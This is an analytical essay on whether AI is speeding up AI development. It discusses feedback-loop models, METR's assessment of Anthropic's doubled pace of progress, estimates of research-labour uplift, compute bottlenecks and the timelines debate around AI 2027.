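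Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. The acceleration could still spread, because a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores might discover something more widely useful, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples. The distinction also affects their calibration, since a rise in ECI could partly reflect narrow progress.

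A speed-up can also end because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI keeps halving the compute one part needs but can't improve the other. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.3. The successive gains in A are 33%, 20% and 11%, and A can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

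A spurt can also be limited by how little room for improvement is left. If the programs that control a chip already use 50% of its capacity, perfecting them can only double their efficiency. AI probably helps most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

An experiment at METR tested an AI agent on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The researchers interviewed contributors and estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements for much less than that, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and experiments. This result comes from a single run, and newer models made better use of long budgets in Jaffe and Sherburn's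 tests.

The 15% threshold leaves out another loop, which the levelling off also affects. AI researchers can find ways to run AI systems on less compute, which lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and some of those can work on better training methods. Together, this loop and the main one could pass the threshold even if neither would alone. But if the extra AI researchers soon run out of easy improvements, they add little.

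### Loops that run through revenue

Better AI also earns money that can buy more chips. This loop could speed up capability growth, though the acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion.

For a single company, the loop looks strong. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 15% a point. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, investment in training compute rises in proportion to revenue. Multiplying 15% by the capability response of 6.5 gives this loop alone a strength of about 1. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. If capability grew by 15 ECI points a year, that would reduce the loop's strength to between 0.7 and 0.8.

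The strengths of separate loops add up in this model, so a revenue loop of 0.7 and a software loop of 0.6 would together exceed the threshold. A forecaster who considers only the software loop could therefore miss an acceleration.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the revenue loop is that strong. Revenue grew not only because models improved but also because more people learned to use AI and companies devoted more chips to serving customers. Investors have paid for much of the compute, so spending depends more on their expectations than on current sales.

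The feedback loop is weaker for the whole industry than for one company, because one company can take chips from its competitors. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

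Long lead times also slow revenue loops, and local opposition can slow them further. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same problem in the way that epidemiologists study an outbreak. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

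reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the reproduction number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI systems.

This is essentially the same threshold in different notation. If the exponents of the research equation are constant, σ corresponds to β, and χ × a corresponds to λ times the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in A. The result is the loop strength of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev calls their condition closely related, and shows that more staff or compute can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

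In his simulations, Burtsev assumes a limit to what current methods can achieve and places artificial general intelligence halfway to that limit and superintelligence at 80%. Without feedback, reaching the halfway point takes 24 years.

| Value of a | Highest reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
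| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Even a reproduction number that never exceeds 0.2 brings the 80% mark forward by 22 years. In every case with feedback, the number ends up below 1 as the limit gets close, so even a self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary. Burtsev says there are no direct estimates of a, of how χ changes as AI improves, or of how quickly progress gets harder, and chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

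Burtsev adds that, however much research a company does, a gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it grows at most 2.25-fold a year if the cycle is six months, and about fivefold if the cycle is three months. This gives Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times a more practical use, because even a rough figure could be used to set an upper bound on how quickly an acceleration could unfold.

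The model also covers companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The number for the two together is 1.1. An estimate based on Anthropic alone could therefore be correct and still miss an acceleration across the industry.

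The reproduction number is no easier to measure than the three factors that Cunningham and colleagues multiply. But a company could test χ separately by recording the improvements its AI systems propose, checking which ones reach the next model, and comparing their measured benefit before and after. A low χ would mean that much of what AI discovers is lost before it can help with further research.

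### The data that would narrow the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could measure and share. The most useful ones are:

| Company data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including reinforcement learning | Growth of A, capability response |
| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help as much as more compute |
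| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, year by year | Growth of research effort, effort response |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of human labour |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Effort response |
| A randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps staff | Effort response |

Companies have begun to release some of this. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its compute, and plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that all frontier companies regularly report their use of compute and have auditors verify the reports. The text-prediction record that Kaplan released, combined with each model's training compute, would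 give a much better estimate of A for initial training, but wouldn't cover the later stages.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn, because the figures that would inform them may also help competitors. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A randomised trial would measure the most uncertain factor directly, but it would have to compare models that are far apart in capability. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain in research output from a 15% gain, which is difficult when projects vary so much. Over a ten-point gap, those rates compound to a 2.4-fold gain and a fourfold gain. A company could run such a trial by giving some teams its newest model and others one from about eight months earlier.

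## Whether AI has already sped up AI development

No trial of that kind has answered the question, so the most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

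METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising.

### What METR measured

The estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is equivalent to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Mowshowitz notes that the earlier estimate was about 1.7 in the safety report for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

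METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Other factors probably also contributed in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, because progress is now 1.9 times its old rate and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

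So far AI has sped up AI development mostly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

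Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check the 80% figure, though they can still examine the AECI trend. METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

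There is some reason to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

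Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a document it published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

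### Other explanations for the faster pace

The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

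One unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview, might explain part of the rise. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in the model to human research. If Mythos was a one-off jump, a line drawn through the models before and after it will look steeper than the underlying trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fitted quite well if growth afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would be a smaller acceleration than the line without a jump implies, but a jump with no change in the growth rate didn't fit the data.

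Another explanation is that Anthropic has only now had the speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the growth rate of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled once, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025, then rose once by about the same factor. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's speed-up might have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

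This explanation fits the size of the change well. It could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since their faster growth was already under way during the earlier period. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that reasons at length, in February 2025, and would have to have scaled up the new kind of training well after introducing it. The explanation also conflicts with METR's 80%, and only people who have seen the redacted evidence can judge how serious the conflict is.

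If a better training method caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a steeper but straight line. If AI systems doing research caused it and are still improving, the line should bend upwards.

Comparing companies also guards against the common mistake of assuming that when growth in an industry total speeds up, the companies in it are growing faster too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same can happen to the highest ECI score when a new company takes the lead.

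### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised the output of research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this increase is about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts with effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). Research labour can speed up only A. Suppose A and C used to contribute one unit of growth each. To double total growth from two units to four while C still contributes one, A has to grow three times as fast as before. If A had contributed twice as much as C, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up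 and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The lower end looks more likely for Anthropic if Kaplan is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, because A needs to grow only twice as fast when C contributes almost nothing.

Labour is in turn only one of the things that improve A, because researchers need compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight:

growth rate of A ∝ √(L × E)

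If experimental compute (E) stays on its old path, A grows twice as fast when labour (L) is four times as large, and three times as fast when labour is nine times as large. The uplift in labour is therefore 4 to 9.

The weights make a large difference:

| How much faster A must grow | Labour's weight 0.55 | Labour's weight ½ | Labour's weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 | 6.3 | 16 |
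| 3 times | 7.4 | 9 | 27 |

The formula also assumes that extra labour can make up for missing experiments fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead of 1, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so A could not grow 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate and its explanation are both right, then the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks is wrong, unless experimental compute also grew faster.

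Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring grew quickly enough to offset this at the old pace of progress, but it hasn't sped up, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace.

This last adjustment is the hardest to estimate. Suppose that A used to triple each year and now grows ninefold, and that returns to research are 1 (both exponents equal 1). After six months, A is 1.7 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. Research effort then has to be 1.7 times as large to sustain the new pace, which with equal weights requires three times the labour. An uplift that began at 4 must therefore reach 12 after six months and 36 after a year. With returns of 2 (β at 0.5), it would need to reach only 7 after six months and 12 after a year. An uplift of 10 is a sensible middle value, but 5 or 30 would also be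 consistent with a doubled pace.

A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense means that every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. This speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6 for added staff, Anthropic would need about 46 times as many people to get the same effect, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have achieved it.

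### From tenfold labour to superintelligence

Cotra expects the speed-up to compound. If work that used to take a year now takes a month, it will soon take even less. She projects that this would lead to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the projection naive.

The result depends on how the pace changes from here. During the past year, it doubled while Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress. The table compares four ways it could continue from there, and gives the total progress in years at the old pace:

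| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at double the old pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Rises steadily, from 2 to 3 times the old pace in a year | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 1.2 | 3.4 | 11.6 |

Only the last row describes a feedback loop in which AI's own progress sets the pace. In that row, the next doubling takes about nine months, the one after takes a little over four, and infinitely many doublings fit into just over 17 months. Even so, the first year brings only 3.4 years' worth of progress. Superintelligence within a year requires either that 3.4 years' worth of progress is enough or that the loop is stronger than in this example.

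Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, a rise of about 40% in six months. They also think that each ECI point has recently added more to uplift than the point before. They used several methods to forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

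| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. If the true speed-up were 1.4, or if a new training method caused most of it, several of the dates would move later together. The first date also moves later when the model has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because uplift grows more slowly in the runs that remain.

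An extrapolation over a single year also doesn't account for potential bottlenecks that have not yet slowed progress. METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

### How much of the speed-up came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That leaves experimental compute, which is most of what a developer spends on research. Tadepalli argues that it was a large part of the cause, which would reduce AI's share to less than half.

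The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

Suppose AI makes research labour four times as productive. If experimental compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. But each experiment is worth more to the company, because researchers have more good ideas to test and can write the code for them sooner. If the price per unit of compute stays the same however much the company buys, it should quadruple experimental compute too, which makes progress four times as fast.

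Measured in logarithms, labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other factors.

The assumption that companies can buy more compute at a constant price is doubtful while chips are scarce. If each doubling of experimental compute made the next unit 2.5 times as expensive, a company with a fourfold uplift would add only about 50% more experimental compute. AI would then account for about 80% of the combined effect, or 64% of the whole acceleration.

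Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had good reason to do, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did it. METR doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth can't explain an acceleration. For compute to explain it, experimental compute would have had to grow faster in the past year than before. Knowing how fast experimental compute grew before and after October 2025 would answer much of the question.

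Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI ultimately caused both contributions, and METR's 80% could be right. But the speed-up would still depend on the extra chips. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests.

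The reply also affects Cotra's estimate, which assumes that experimental compute followed its earlier trend. If compute rose in proportion to labour, an uplift of only 2 to 3 would make A grow 2 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A much smaller uplift could therefore explain the same benchmark scores.

### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

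The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much research has sped up. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write them, the AI share is 100%, but the engineer may finish no more projects if the time saved goes into checking the code. The volume of code is more informative because an increase means people are getting more of something done.

Kwa based the estimate of an uplift above 2 on an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in merged code by the second quarter of 2026. The estimate holds only if each line is as good and as concise as before. As a simple illustration, suppose coding has a weight of one third in research labour. If the rest of the work doesn't change, eight times the code doubles output, and 45 times the code raises output to 3.6 times its original level. That is well short of tenfold, although AI also helps with the rest of the work.

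The volume of code may also overstate how much useful work was done. METR's *Notes* include a study from March 2026 in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Anthropic counts only code it has merged, which excludes some bad changes but not unnecessary ones.

The 26% is closer to what forecasters want to know, but Anthropic calculated it using ratings from its own models, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate Claude's role. It is also a share of the work, which may not reflect how important that work is. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, but Claude does help with the rest, so the true speed-up could be much higher. However, METR found that people still make the key contributions in the most important parts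 of training.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor without human help as a stage the company hasn't reached, and none of its figures suggests otherwise. The figures show that Anthropic has quickly handed over a large amount of work to AI, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the best reason to expect more.

### What staff and developers report

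Cotra finds support for the tenfold estimate in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but staff surveys have been poor evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research found that people answering similar surveys struggled to estimate accurately.

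It is also unclear what employees mean when they report a speedup. Redwood Research takes a fourfold uplift to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical employees had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, but Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Claude had reached this level at that time. An employee who finishes one coding task four times as fast could easily report "four times" and mean something much weaker.

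Measured trials can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, but 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the measured benefit is likely to be too low. METR may also have missed the developers who use AI most. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

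### Public discoveries and earlier forecasts

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should arrive faster. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, METR, August 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models.

The rate of public discoveries can be measured without a company's permission and without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. But the rate can rise because more people are looking, or because AI finds many small things that nobody had bothered to look for. It is also least informative about the discoveries that matter most for the feedback loop, because AI companies keep their best training methods secret. A clear rise would make METR's result more believable, but a flat rate would be weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic.

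Earlier forecasts suggest how surprising the assessment was. METR's 2025 pilot survey of forecasters, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, opened by noting that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that some economic models predicted many years of progress would then follow in a few months. The doubled pace came much sooner, while people were still leading most of the work. METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

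Later forecasts missed it too. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Less than three months before their update, the highest probability that Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assigned to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4%. In February, Kwa described a simple model in which AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

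A result that surprises nearly everyone should change forecasts, but it should also make forecasters suspect that the measurement is wrong. METR wouldn't rule out a true speed-up of 1.3, which would have been close to what Greenblatt expected. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong, and all of them now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is a large change to base mainly on one assessment, even a careful one.

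### Why a doubled pace doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration

Faster progress can come from a one-time increase in research effort, but the speedup fades. Suppose returns to research are 1, with both exponents equal to 1, and effort normally triples each year, so A does too. AI then doubles effort once and never improves again as a researcher. The growth rate of A doubles at first, then falls because easy ideas run out sooner. It is about 40% above its old level after six months and 20% above it after a year.

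Anthropic's pace seems to have stayed high for about a year, so something must have kept adding to research effort or made progress easier. The most likely explanation is AI's growing uplift. But this doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself with compute and human labour fixed, because neither was fixed. Anthropic was adding chips quickly, and its models improved partly because of the people and compute used to build them.

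Davidson considers how METR's assessment changes each stage of the feedback loop. The link from higher ECI scores to more research labour now looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the index was enough for a very large increase in labour. The link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger. METR's result is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster compute growth, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Many new methods might also appear only when training runs get larger.

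Davidson thinks the last link, from research effort to higher scores, may be a bit stronger too. His reasoning applies even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. In that case, if growth in hiring and experimental compute didn't accelerate either, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before. That would suggest a stronger loop, though a new training method can make progress easier for a year without making it permanently easier.

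Even with a tenfold uplift, a company's loop may fade when its compute stops growing. On dprkay's chart, the AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If uplift had risen from 1 to 10 over those 29 points, each point would have added about 8% to labour and, with equal weights, about 4% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop needs 15%. The latest points may have added more than the average, and faster growth in A would lower the threshold.

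Davidson thinks the assessment is definite but not overwhelming evidence that progress is accelerating, and says it "could still go either way". He is more confident that AI will soon be able to do all the research, and that progress would then become much faster whether or not it kept accelerating. Repeating METR's measurement would help show whether progress is accelerating. If Anthropic's scores were still rising at twice the old rate a year from now, AI's growing uplift would only be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they were rising at three or four times the old rate, with no faster growth in experimental compute, that would be much harder to explain without a strong feedback loop.

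## What a compute slowdown does once AI does the research

Compute growth may slow at almost the same time as AI research becomes automated. The leading companies' total compute will probably start growing more slowly between 2027 and 2029, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Most models change one of these conditions and hold the other fixed. But automated researchers run on chips, so slower compute growth also limits how fast their workforce can grow.

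### Adding AI labour to the research equation

When Whitfill and colleagues found that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, their model had no research labour in it. An appendix to their paper adds labour by defining research effort as E^(1−α) × L^α. The exponent α is labour's weight. If it is 0.5, 1% more labour raises effort by 0.5%. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at this rate:

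g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

While people do the research, g_L depends on hiring, which can continue even if chips are scarce. Once AI does the research, labour is proportional to K × A, the compute that runs AI researchers multiplied by how much each unit of it achieves. If K and E keep constant shares of a company's compute, they grow at the same rate, so g_L = g_E + g_A. Putting this into the equation and solving for g_A gives:

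g_A = (λ/β) × g_E ÷ (1 − α × λ/β)

The numerator is the growth rate A would have if experimental compute were the only input. The denominator adds the feedback from better algorithms, which increase research labour. With λ/β at 1 and α at 0.5, the denominator is 0.5, so the feedback doubles the growth rate.

The growth rate of A is still proportional to g_E, so if compute's growth rate halves, A's does too. A company with human researchers can slightly offset a compute slowdown by continuing to hire. If all its researchers run on chips, it loses this option, and the proportionality is exact.

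The formula works only while α × λ/β is below 1. At exactly 1, the growth rate of A keeps rising for as long as compute grows, instead of settling at a steady value. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate is multiplied by 2.3 each year if compute grows fourfold a year, and by 1.3 if compute grows 1.5-fold. Above 1, progress would accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips, so a compute slowdown could delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

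### Four cases

The table shows the factor by which effective compute grows each year in the long run. The calculations use λ/β = 1, α = 0.5 and an assumed tripling of human research labour every year. These are round numbers for illustration, not forecasts.

| Who does the research | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 3.2 |
| AI | 64 | 3.4 |

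In the first case, A grows by a factor of √(4 × 3), or about 3.5, a year. Training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows about 14-fold. When AI does the research, A grows at twice the rate of compute, which is 4², or 16-fold, a year, and effective compute grows 64-fold.

Using AI systems as researchers makes a huge difference when compute grows quickly but almost none when it grows slowly. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, A grows 2.25-fold, so the AI workforce grows 3.4-fold (1.5 × 2.25), which is barely faster than the growth of the human workforce it replaced.

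The outcome changes completely with higher returns to research. This table sets λ/β to 1.6 and leaves everything else the same:

| Who does the research | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 5.0 |
| AI | about 260,000 | 38 |

Now α × λ/β is 0.8, and A grows at eight times the rate of compute. Growth of 260,000-fold a year is unrealistic, because algorithms would run into some limit almost at once. The 38-fold growth with slow compute is more informative because it exceeds the 29-fold growth that people achieve with fast compute, so AI-run research would more than make up for the slowdown. The two growth rates are equal when λ/β is about 1.57.

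Most central estimates of λ/β for AI lie between 0.95 and 1.9, some below that value and some above it. Labour's weight is also uncertain, and published estimates range from about one third to two thirds. If λ/β is 0.95 and compute grows 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year with the lower weight and 4.3-fold with the higher.

The cases also assume that doubling A doubles research labour. If it instead quadruples labour, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, AI-run research has no steady growth rate even in the first table. But if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, experimental compute alone sets the long-run pace. Effective compute would then grow only 2.25-fold a year in the slow case of the first table, whether humans or AI did the research.

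### The first years after AI takes over

Growth in A could take years to reach these long-run rates, and it takes longer when compute grows more slowly. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate of A moves about halfway to its long-run value in ten months if compute grows fourfold a year. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the same change takes nearly three years.

Suppose people have been doing the research, compute has been growing fourfold a year and effective compute 14-fold. AI then takes over and immediately supplies ten times as much labour. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. The table gives the growth of effective compute in each year that follows, with λ/β at 1:

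| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People continue, compute growth slows to 1.5-fold | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| AI takes over, compute growth slows to 1.5-fold | 11.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AI takes over, compute growth stays fourfold | 52 | 58 | 61 | 64 |

Over the three years, the AI researchers produce about seven times as much effective compute as people would with the same chips. The extra growth comes mainly from the sudden increase in labour and fades as the easier ideas run out.

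In the first year after compute slows, progress is almost as fast as before. A forecaster might conclude that AI had overcome the chip shortage, even though growth was already falling. To detect the decline, the forecaster would need to know how fast progress would have been without the shortage, so a company's figures on experimental compute matter as much as its capability scores.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

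In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known attempt to put dates on automated research. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's time-horizon trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model bent the trend upwards in two ways. First, AI assistance sped up research by a factor that rose from about 1.1 to 8.5 as AI neared that level. Second, the model gave a 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less progress than the one before. The model treated labour as the only input to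 research and left out the compute used for experiments.

The second feature drew the strongest criticism. Shrinking doublings have a finite total even if AI assistance never speeds up research. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then:

time to an infinite horizon = t ÷ (1 − d)

If the first doubling takes five months and d is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) objected that the model therefore reached a singularity at about the same time wherever it began. titotal also argued that many different curves fitted the few data points equally well, and that the faster growth since 2024 was probably a blip or a steeper exponential.

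For example, the curve reaches a month of work (167 hours) after 31 months if it starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, and after 48 months if it starts from one millisecond. Starting from a horizon 900,000 times shorter therefore delays the result by less than a year and a half. On an ordinary exponential with five-month doublings, the delay would be more than eight years.

The forecasters replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change how long the first doubling takes. They argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so if a system had a millisecond horizon, its first doubling would take much longer. This is a fair answer to the millisecond example, but it leaves open whether successive doublings get easier.

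They gave two reasons to expect that. One was Kwa and colleagues' point that sufficiently general AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. The other was that as tasks get longer, they depend more on the same general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new specialised knowledge, but an AI system that can manage a 1,000-year project already has most of the skills for a 2,000-year one.

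Both arguments are better evidence of where the curve ends than of when it starts to bend. Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and found that the formula made doublings too easy before then. METR's older tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so they couldn't be used to check this guess. The forecasters still concluded that a 45% weight for the curve had been too low. By contrast, *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay responding to the dispute, reports that its author set the weight to roughly zero when trying out the code.

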